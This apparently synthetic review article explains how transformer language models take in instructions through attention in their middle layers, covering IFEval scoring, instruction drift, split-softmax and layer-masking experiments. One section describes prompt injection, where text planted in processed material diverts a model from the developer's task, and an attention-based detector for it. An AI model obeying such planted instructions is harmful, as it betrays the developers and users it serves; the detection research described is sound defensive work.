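# Middle-Layer Attention and Instruction Following in Language Models

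## How a transformer reads an instruction, and the claim about its middle layers

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Instruction following is its ability to continue the text according to directions in it, such as a role to play, a language to use, a format, or a rule. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Several lines of research suggest that a transformer takes in its instructions around the middle of the stack, through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Damage to attention in those layers might therefore remove much of a model's instruction following but leave most of its knowledge and fluency intact.

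For example, a developer might write "Always answer in French" in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and sets how the model should behave. A user then asks in English how to cook pasta. The model should explain how in French, so the word "French" near the start of the text has to affect every word of the answer, with an English question in between.

### From a chat to a row of vectors

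The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used model library, describes how software turns a list of messages into one such sequence, adding control tokens that mark who is speaking. Two models built from the same base model can use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. In the pasta case, the sequence is roughly a marker for the system role, the sentence about French, a marker for the user, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's answer. From that last marker, the model predicts the first word of its reply.

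The labels vary. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its open gpt-oss models, the "system" message holds items such as the current date, and the "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer writes available to later layers, unless one of them removes it.

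A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. If one leaves out normalisation, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, do in their survey, a layer updates the stream $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(y_i)$$

The heads take in all positions up to $i$. The MLP takes in only $y_i$.

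### How attention moves a word

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the formula that each head still computes:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get that position's query, key and value, which are rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ measures how well they match. The head divides this score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, so that scores don't grow with $d$. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives attention weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the stream at position $i$.

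Suppose a head at the marker that opens the answer gives "French" a score of 2 and each of 19 other positions a score of 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.4$, "French" gets 7.4/26.4 of the weight, or 28 percent. If the conversation grows to 500 positions and the other positions still score 0, the share for "French" drops to about 1.5 percent. To keep finding the word in a long conversation, a head must score it much higher than the other positions.

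Causal masking prevents each token from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. The state at "French" is therefore the same whether the user goes on to ask about pasta or tax law. Because later tokens cannot change earlier states, the model can compute each token's keys and values once in every layer and store them in the KV cache for new tokens to attend to. During generation, the system prompt remains only as these cached vectors.

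The MLP has no comparable access to other positions. In the original design it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

and recent models change the nonlinearity but keep the principle, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) restates: the layer applies the same function to each position independently. The keys and values, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, put it, are the only components of a transformer block that observe earlier tokens.

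Attention is therefore the only way for "French" to affect a later position. If we replace the word with "German" and hold everything else fixed, only that position differs at the input to the first layer. Normalisation and the MLP work within a position, so they can alter the difference there but cannot carry it to other positions. A later position changes only if one of its heads puts weight on a position that has already changed. If no head does, the first word of the answer is unchanged.

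Once the model has written "Pour", that token becomes part of the input, and its vector favours French continuations even without the system prompt. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on prompts written in the language in which it should reply. Only 59.3 percent of its replies to French prompts were in French on every line. The figure rose to 84.0 percent when the researchers replaced a single token, the one at which a reply first slipped into another language, with the token a multilingual version of the model would have chosen. Their prompts implied the language rather than commanding it, but even with an explicit instruction, an answer that stays in French for ten sentences is poor evidence that the model used the instruction ten times.

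### Two routes to the answer

On the direct route, a head at the marker that opens the answer attends to "French" itself. On the indirect route, a token between "French" and the marker attends to "French" first. For example, the question mark after "pasta" receives information about the language in one layer, and the marker receives it in a later layer by attending to the question mark. The indirect route needs at least two layers, and a model may well use both routes.

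An experimenter has to distinguish between an instruction's direct route to the answer and its indirect route through the question's tokens. Suppose someone stops the answer's tokens from attending to the system prompt and the reply still comes out in French. The model may not have used the system prompt, or the question's tokens may have already picked up the instruction and passed it on to the answer's tokens.

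Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, offer some evidence of such a handover for very short task instructions. They gave Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters prompts that asked, for example, which of two fields to return from a small record. They then replaced the residual stream at the instruction word with the one from a prompt that asked for the other field. Up to a certain layer, this swap usually flipped the answer, and beyond that layer it almost never did. In the 8-billion model, a swap at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect before that layer and began to work shortly after it, but never as strongly as the swap at the instruction word. So the information leaves the instruction word, and at least part of it reaches the end of the prompt. The weaker effect there would be consistent with the model also keeping some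 of the information at positions in between, which the experiment did not test.

Other papers examine particular tokens through which information passes. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) focuses on the last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) reports that the instruction's tokens clearly act as a relay in models that handle both images and text. They gather the relevant cues from the picture and text, and the generated tokens depend little on attending to those cues directly. A system prompt's tokens cannot gather cues from the question that follows, because causal masking prevents them from attending to later tokens. Tokens after the instruction would have to gather those cues instead.

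### Task instructions, standing instructions and how to score them

The user's question about pasta is a task instruction because it names one operation on one input. "Always answer in French" is a standing instruction, meant to apply throughout the conversation. Hugging Face gives the example of a chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate, and OpenAI gives "Always respond in riddles".

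Most layer-by-layer experiments use task instructions, often with one-word answers, and their results may not carry over to standing instructions, such as an instruction to always answer in French. A model that has to return one field from a record needs its instruction once, but a standing instruction has to reach every new position of the answer, because the residual stream at each position starts with only the latest token. The model must therefore retrieve the language each time from the system prompt, a relay token or the French it has already written. It must also combine the instruction with requests the developer didn't foresee, and sometimes with a user's request for the opposite, which raises a separate question of priority.

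Researchers need an objective score to test whether damaging a model harms its instruction following. The usual one is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or output in the JSON data format. One type matches the pasta case exactly: "Your ENTIRE response should be in {language}, no other language is allowed." IFEval excludes instructions like "Write with a funny tone" because no simple program can check them.

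The checker receives the reply, the type of instruction and its details. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model whose training used the same checker as a source of reward, gives an example where the details are three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker returns true or false for each instruction. IFEval then reports the share of individual instructions that the model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed all of them. The second measure is stricter. If a model follows each of two instructions 90 percent of the time, independently, it follows both in only 81 percent of prompts.

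Scoring also has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring passes it if any of eight variants passes, such as one with the asterisks for bold type removed or one without an opening line like "Sure, here it is". This avoids failing some replies that a crude text match would wrongly reject, but it can also pass a reply that is too long, because removing the first line shortens it. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the instructions under strict scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 Small followed 55.8 percent. Harder tests have followed, including IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) also mentions M-IFEval, which has rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish.

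IFEval only partly suits the question about middle layers. Its language check ignores content, so a reply in French passes even if it is off topic, which helps separate instruction following from knowledge. But IFEval puts the instructions in the same message as the task and checks only one reply, so a model could score well and still stop replying in French by the fifth turn of a conversation.

### What the layers are supposed to do

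The expectation that middle layers process instructions comes from a common account of what layers at different depths do. In this account, early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers interpret the text and identify the task, and late layers select the next token. The middle layers run from about a quarter to three quarters of the model's depth, roughly layers 8 to 24 of 32, though studies define the range differently.

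*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) gives a careful version of the claim, as a hypothesis with four stages. First, the model joins neighbouring tokens into coherent units, a step that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces in part from the weights alone. Next, layers that rely heavily on attention build up features of the task and the things under discussion. After about the halfway point, MLPs start to turn these features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. The paper adds that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

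Their main experiment fits poorly with any strong claim about the middle layers. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers were remarkably robust, and the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original's prediction accuracy. However, they tested the models on ordinary prose and other documents, so the result doesn't show whether a model missing a middle layer would still obey a system prompt.

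More recent evidence is mixed. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave models four worked examples and then a multiple-choice question. The permitted answers (A, B, C, D) rose to the top of the model's predictions within the first half of the layers, and the choice among them came later. This seems to fit the account, with the form of the answer settled before its content. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) provides evidence against it. Most middle layers in that study turn the residual stream by similarly small angles for most inputs, which suggests that many layers average out one another's errors more than they do distinct jobs in sequence. Zheng and colleagues also describe four stages, but with movement back and forth between them. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) states the early-middle-late account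 plainly but is weaker support than it appears. Its best layers for telling right answers from wrong ones lie at 56 to 70 percent of depth in five models, but the shallowest setting it tried was 60 percent, so it could hardly have found them in the first half.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, determines the language and concept of its output. Their prompts showed five word translations and left a sixth to complete. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a German-to-Italian prompt about one word into a French-to-Chinese prompt about another. When they did this before layer 12, the model still gave the second prompt's word in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16, it gave the second prompt's word in Italian. After that, it gave the first prompt's word in Italian. The model therefore determines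 the language near layer 12 and the concept a few layers later, both in the middle of the stack. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual questions found the opposite order.

Yet French words seem to appear much later. Nie and colleagues decoded the intermediate states of Llama3-8B for four other languages and found mostly English tokens through the early and middle layers, with a steep switch to the target language only in the last few. When the model replied in the wrong language, that late switch had failed. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) adds a vector for the desired language to the states of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. Skipping layers 1 and 2 weakened the method most, but skipping layers 22 to 27 also weakened it more than skipping the middle layers. A model may therefore have encoded "French" by its middle layers and still answer in English because something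 failed in the late layers.

### Three claims in one

The claim about middle layers and instructions is really three claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

One is that the model takes in its instructions in the middle layers. If so, in the pasta case, hiding the word "French" from all later tokens should ruin the reply if the hiding starts at layer 4 of 32, but make little difference if it starts at layer 26. That result would not show that instructions are special, because facts in the prompt also seem to pass to later tokens by about two thirds of the way up. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked three 32-layer models for the capital of Italy and swapped in the internal state for "France" at the country's name. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower part of the stack and "Rome" when it was in the top third. On arithmetic, however, a fourth model, Llemma-7B, fell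 to chance level when the researchers removed attention from its upper layers.

Another claim is that attention is the mechanism behind instruction following. In one sense this is true by construction, since only attention connects two positions. The claim is informative only if it also means that particular heads pick out the instruction and that their output determines whether the model complies. Alternatively, attention may only carry information from the instruction to later positions, where MLPs turn it into behaviour. Nie and colleagues found that the neurons that mattered most when a reply switched out of the intended language were in the MLPs of the last layers, which favours this alternative, at least for that kind of failure. Large attention weights don't settle the question either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments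 in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same.

The third claim is that disruption in the middle layers harms instruction following more than it harms other abilities. This is the boldest of the three and the hardest to test, because damage anywhere in a network tends to hurt every ability a little, and a fair comparison needs tests that are about equally sensitive to such damage. Suppose a model is asked for advice on cooking pasta and told to answer in French. If the damaged model gives sound advice in fluent English, that would support the claim, whereas bad advice in French would count against it.

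## What attention patterns show when models follow or lose an instruction

The least intrusive test of the claim about middle layers is to record the attention weights a model already computes as it works. If a model takes in its instructions through attention in the middle layers, heads there should put a lot of weight on an instruction when the model follows it and less when the model loses it. Several studies report something close to this, though the change often appears in early layers too.

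### Adding up attention to an instruction

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single prompt produces 1,024 attention patterns. Researchers have to condense them. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, take one head at a time and add up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the tokens of the instruction. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and instruction $I$, the sum is

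$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Hung and colleagues measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the instruction. They measure it at the last token because that token affects the output most directly. In the pasta example, a value of 0.3 at the marker that opens the answer would mean that the head gives 30 percent of its attention to "Always answer in French".

The result is a grid with one number for each head in each layer. Most studies condense the grid further, and how they do it limits what they can find. An average over all heads can hide a large change in a few of them, and an average over all layers hides where a change happened. A sum over the instruction's tokens tends to grow with the length of the instruction, while an average per token does not.

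### When inserted text diverts the model

Hung and colleagues studied prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants a new instruction in the material a model is processing. For example, a developer asks the model to correct the grammar of a text, and the text contains a request to do something else. In this study, the developer's instructions set tasks such as detecting spam or judging sentiment, and for four of the five models they were in the system prompt.

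In Llama-3-8B, certain heads gave the developer's instruction much less attention when the prompt contained inserted text, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The attention moved to the inserted instruction, a shift that Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect. Among the several insertion styles they compared, those that diverted the model more often also left less attention on the original instruction, summed over all heads.

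Only some heads show the effect. To find them, the researchers measured each head's attention to the instruction on clean prompts and on prompts with inserted text, and kept the head if

$$\mu_{\text{clean}}-k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}>\mu_{\text{inserted}}+k\,\sigma_{\text{inserted}}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. With their default of $k=4$, the two means must differ by more than four times the sum of the two standard deviations. This step needed only 30 random sentences that GPT-4 wrote, with and without a simple inserted instruction. The focus score of a new prompt is the average of $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$ over the selected heads, and the detector rejects the prompt if the score falls below a threshold.

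The usual measure for such a detector is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random clean prompt gets a higher focus score than a random prompt with inserted text. Guessing gives 0.5. On one benchmark, the focus score had an AUROC of 1.00 for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 0.99 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99. Two detectors that companies trained for this purpose scored 0.69 and 0.97 on the first benchmark, and 0.90 and 0.75 on the second.

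For Llama-3-8B on the second benchmark, Hung and colleagues also varied $k$:

| Selection | Approximate number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| $k=0$ | 855 | 0.824 |
| $k=1$ | 438 | 0.825 |
| $k=2$ | 106 | 0.906 |
| $k=3$ | 22 | 0.985 |
| $k=4$ | 3 | 0.986 |
| $k=5$ | 1 | 0.869 |

At the best setting, about three heads separate the two kinds of prompt much better than the average of all heads, which supports the idea that particular heads pick out the instruction. In all five models, most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones, so the evidence favours a role for both early and middle layers over the middle layers alone.

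A low focus score is good evidence that a prompt contains a rival instruction, but much weaker evidence that the model followed it. The labels behind the detection results record whether a prompt contained inserted text, not whether the model acted on it. Some insertions failed, since the styles of insertion differed in how often they succeeded. Yet on the first benchmark, the focus score separated almost every prompt with inserted text from the clean ones. Attention to the developer's instruction must therefore have dropped in many cases where the model kept following it.

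### Instruction drift and attention decay

A model can also stop following a standing instruction without an attacker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. They wrote 100 system prompts, including "Always reply in French." To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question, such as what a tourist should do in London. A short program then scored the reply. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the reply was in French.

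In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more consistently, but its adherence still fell by about 10 percent. Li and colleagues call this instruction drift and suspected that attention to the system prompt fades as the conversation grows.

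The softmax makes that plausible, for a whole system prompt as for the single word "French". Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens, and a head gives each of them a score 2 higher than it gives any other token, which again means a factor of about 7.4. With 450 other tokens in the context, the system prompt's share of the head's attention is

$$\frac{50\times 7.4}{50\times 7.4+450}\approx 45\%$$

With 4,950 other tokens, the same formula gives about 7 percent. The gap would have to rise from 2 to about 4.4 to keep the figure at 45 percent, because the required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of competing tokens.

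A head with a gap of 8 is less vulnerable, since the system prompt would still hold 97 percent of its attention among 4,950 other tokens. Hung and colleagues found that the focus score of Llama-3-8B fell only slightly as they lengthened the text to process. This may be because they had selected heads that respond strongly to the instruction, which are less affected by dilution.

Li and colleagues directly measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt, but in a smaller model than the one they had tested for drift. They plotted one head in LLaMA2-7B, the 11th in layer 24 of 32, across 12 conversations. The share barely changed while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If dilution were the only cause, the share should also have fallen during replies, because the model's own tokens should dilute the system prompt as much as the user's do.

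They explain this geometrically, using a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation. They assume that the vectors of the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone and that the attention heads map vectors in this cone back into it. Under these assumptions, they prove that whatever the model generates stays close to the cone. A user's text can point in new directions and widen the cone, so the system prompt accounts for less and less of the space in use. This matches the shape of the plot, but the proof is about where vectors lie and is connected to the fall in attention only by analogy.

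Their remedy, split-softmax, changes the attention weights during generation. If the system prompt holds a share $\pi$ of a head's attention, the method raises it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^{k}}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^{k}}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $k=0.5$, a share of 7 percent becomes 26 percent. The weights still sum to 1, and their proportions stay the same within the system prompt and within the rest of the text.

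In LLaMA2-chat-70B, stronger split-softmax settings kept replies closer to the system prompt but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also lowered MMLU accuracy. When both methods lowered accuracy by the same amount, split-softmax worked better than repetition early in a conversation and worse later.

Split-softmax shows that extra attention to a system prompt can strengthen the prompt's effect, and *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) develops this approach further. It doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift, because extra attention might counteract drift from any cause. Split-softmax also acts on every head in every layer, so its success isn't evidence that the middle layers are especially important.

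*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing dilution itself. It describes a correction to attention that grows with the logarithm of the context's length, as the calculation above would suggest. The correction made the model follow instructions better, but it also made the model echo them and slightly worse at predicting text. In multi-turn conversations, it helped no more than a constant boost of the same average size.

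### Whether decay explains drift

Attention decay has become a common explanation for drift, often alongside others. *Rhea* (2025) attributes drift to early errors that spread through later turns, instructions buried under the model's own output, and a gradual shift of focus to recent content. It also describes standard attention as giving every token equal weight. This is wrong for any trained head that favours some tokens over others, which the softmax is designed to allow.

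Dilution does not fully explain why models lose instructions, because the content of the text matters as well as the amount. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles of fictional characters and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models drifted out of character in interviews about the character's life and opinions, and drifted faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. As they drifted, their replies came to resemble those of the same model without a role. All the conversations fitted well within the models' context windows, so none of the instructions had been cut off.

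The difference between the two kinds of conversation suggests that content matters. Unlike a request for a recipe, an interview question about the character's life brings the role back into the recent text. Attention may still be involved, since the model can attend to those recent reminders, but the number of tokens since the system prompt would not reflect them.

Steady decay is also hard to reconcile with how drift changes over time. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from their goals levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark with simulated users, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In the dilution example, the instruction's share of attention keeps falling towards zero. One head's share could fall this way while behaviour stayed level, for instance if other heads kept attending to the instruction or the model's earlier replies carried it forward.

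Reminders are another test, because they repeat the instruction near the end of the context. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

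Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. The most effective message came from a separate model that compared the student's recent behaviour with its starting point and generated a short instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. This message slowed the decline by 87 percent, but no method stopped the drift.

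Each of these messages stayed in the context for the next reply only. When the description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a repetition and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one. Attention decay would predict this pattern, although the second figure includes the steep decline at the start of the conversation. The advantage of the tailored instruction is harder to explain by decay. All three kinds of message put fresh text about the role close to the reply, so distance cannot account for the difference between them. Perhaps the models could still retrieve the description but failed to infer what it required at that moment. Leins and colleagues did not measure attention, and they say their results fit both decay and growing interference from other text.

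Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer contexts, using 57 real coding-agent sessions of up to 2,484 user turns. At points along each session, they asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best, and another model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to an assistant's usual manner. They then asked the same question after filler text with the same length and turn structure. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects the session's content rather than its length.

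In one session used to compare models, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Across all sessions, run mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced points and then declined slightly. It averaged only 0.165 points, and judges from different model families disagreed even on its direction. In a later test of models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

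The sessions also included 169 compactions, in which the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version to free up space. If drift came from crowding, compaction should reduce it. The average change was −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect.

This study is a limited test of attention decay. The persona is the manner that a model acquired in training, so the context may contain no instruction for attention to lose. Most runs also showed the model a fixed-size window of the session, which limits how much a compaction could shorten the text, but a rerun with the full history reproduced the early onset. The study gives good reason not to rely on compaction to restore a model's usual manner, but it doesn't show whether compaction would help a model return to a system prompt that says "Always answer in French".

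Models can also lose instructions within a single message. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave models between two and ten checkable instructions at once. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88 percent of them when there were two and 66 percent when there were ten. They attribute part of the decline to conflict between instructions, such as a demand for 300 words and a ban on repeating any word. Compliance was lower on prompts with higher conflict scores. However, the score counts how often a model fails at least one instruction in a pair, so a single difficult instruction can raise it even without a real conflict.

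Attention decay probably contributes to drift, because repeating instructions in recent text and raising their attention weights both help. But decay doesn't easily explain why drift depends on the kind of conversation, or why a tailored correction works so much better than a repeated description. None of these behavioural studies recorded attention, so they provide no evidence about layers.

### Attention to constraints when a model reasons first

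Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared layers in *When Thinking Fails*. They asked models to reason step by step before answering and measured how well the answers met the constraints in the prompt. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 85.6 to 77.3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only slightly, from 90.6 to 90.2. Only Mixtral-8x7B improved, from 53.0 to 56.4.

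Some of the loss may come from the scoring. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. It did so, but was scored as failing because its reasoning contained commas.

To see whether reasoning drew attention away from the constraints, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated one. They then computed the average weight on these tokens at every layer $l$ and every step $t$ of the answer:

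$$\alpha^{(l,t)}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraint tokens and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over all heads in the layer. They call this constraint attention. For each prompt, they took the average constraint attention during an answer without reasoning and subtracted the average during an answer with reasoning.

In most cases, reasoning lowered attention to the constraints. The drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when it made it better, particularly in early-to-middle layers. The layer plots come from two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and each instruction constrained only a single reply.

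Dilution alone would produce some of this drop, because the reasoning adds tokens between the prompt and the answer. It doesn't readily explain why the drop was larger when reasoning did harm, since both groups used reasoning. Longer reasoning in the harmed group could explain it, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well a model followed its instructions. The difference between the groups is therefore the most informative part of the result, and it appears in roughly the same layers where Hung and colleagues saw the distraction effect. However, the plots average over all heads, so they can't show whether a few heads were responsible.

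A later study, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that the model's correct solution already met. The added constraints caused failures anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved an average of 91.4 percent of the problems it had solved before, and many models of 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65 and 82 percent of theirs.

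The researchers then examined attention on mathematics problems in seven models. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that held half of a head's attention, and measured how over-represented the constraint's tokens were in that set. The models attended more to the constraints in failed solutions than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

The two findings are compatible because the papers define failure differently. *When Thinking Fails* counts a failure when a model breaks a constraint, while Qi and colleagues count one when it gets the problem wrong, even if it meets every constraint. Too little attention to a constraint might lead a model to break it, and too much might distract the model from the problem. Qi and colleagues also averaged over only the last four layers, so their result has no bearing on the middle layers.

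### What attention weights leave open

A high attention weight does not necessarily affect the answer, because the value the head copies may contain little about the instruction. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* calls attention weights an unreliable proxy for the flow of information because of attention sinks, tokens that get a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. The first token of a text is often a sink. If a researcher counts it as part of the system prompt, much of the attention that seems to go to the instructions may have nothing to do with them.

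Some failures don't show up in the attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how one model handled instructions not to use a certain word, comparing 624 failures with 1,876 successes. The balance of attention between the forbidden word and the negation did not distinguish the two groups. They differed in late layers, where attention pushed against the word and the MLPs pushed towards it. In failures, the MLPs' push was stronger and attention's was weaker. A head can evidently attend to an instruction without changing the output enough for the model to follow it.

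*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a similar result for models that control robots. Across 48 observations, the attention weight on the words that distinguished one instruction from another had a correlation of −0.010 with success. The confidence interval ran from −0.250 to 0.212, so a weak relationship remains possible. The paper warns against concluding that attention never differs between models that follow instructions and models that don't.

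A low attention weight can also mislead, because the instruction may reach the answer indirectly, through the tokens of the user's question. Hung and colleagues measured attention from the last token, which covers only the direct route.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Suppose a model told to answer in French has slipped into English by the sixth round, and its heads give the system prompt half the weight they gave it at the start. The lower weight may have caused the slip. The slip may instead have lowered the weight, because a head's query comes from the residual stream at the current position, and after several English replies that stream may favour English and match the French instruction less well. A message from the user could also have caused both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their drift data show only that the two declines occur together, which is consistent with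 all three explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the attention and check whether the language of the reply changes with it.

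## Hiding the instruction from a chosen layer onward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) let a model attend to its instructions in the lower layers, blocked that attention in every layer above, and checked whether the model could still do its task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced or froze the internal states of all earlier tokens above a given layer. The idea that models take in their instructions by the middle layers comes largely from these two experiments.

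Sia and colleagues first published their work as a preprint on translation. The final version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and added newer models and code generation.

### The mask

Each prompt had up to three parts: an instruction such as "Translate from English to French", five example sentences with their translations, and the sentence to translate. The researchers separated them only with the neutral markers "Q:" and "A:", rather than labels such as "English:" and "French:", because the stronger models could translate from those labels alone.

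The researchers chose a starting layer $s$ and, from that layer onward, masked the instruction and examples so that no token could attend to them. The model then translated test sentences, and the researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They repeated the test, raising $s$ by one each time, until the mask covered only the last layer.

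The mask is an extra term in the attention score. If $U$ is the set of hidden tokens, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+m_j^{(\ell)},\qquad m_j^{(\ell)}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j\in U \text{ and } \ell\ge s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As with causal masking, the hidden tokens get a weight of zero, and the softmax redistributes the freed weight to the other tokens. If a head had 60 percent of its attention on the hidden tokens, each remaining token gets 2.5 times its old weight.

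Below layer $s$, every new word of the translation can still attend to the instruction as usual. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs to attend to the instruction in the upper layers, not whether it could read the instruction once and then do without it. In the pasta example, with $s=20$, the marker that opens the answer can attend to "French" up to layer 19. From layer 20 onward, the model has to get the language from the marker's own residual stream or from other tokens that already carry it from lower layers, such as those of the question.

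### Three phases and a recognition point

When the mask started in the lowest layers, BLEU was close to 0, and starting it one layer later made little difference. Around the middle of the stack, the score rose steeply, with jumps of more than 20 points in the preprint. It then levelled off at or near the score without a mask. Sia and colleagues interpret the first phase as the context having no influence yet, the second as the model locating the task, and the third as the model having fully recognised it. The task-recognition point is the layer where the score levels off.

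| Model | Task | Approximate recognition point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | Layer 25 of 32 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | Layers 15–20 of 30 |
| Llama-7B | English to French | Layer 18 of 32 |
| Llama-7B | French to English | Layer 14 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | Layer 16 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French to English | Layer 13 of 32 |
| StarCoder2 3B | Writing code | Layer 19 of 30 |
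| StarCoder2 7B | Writing code | Layers 20–23 |

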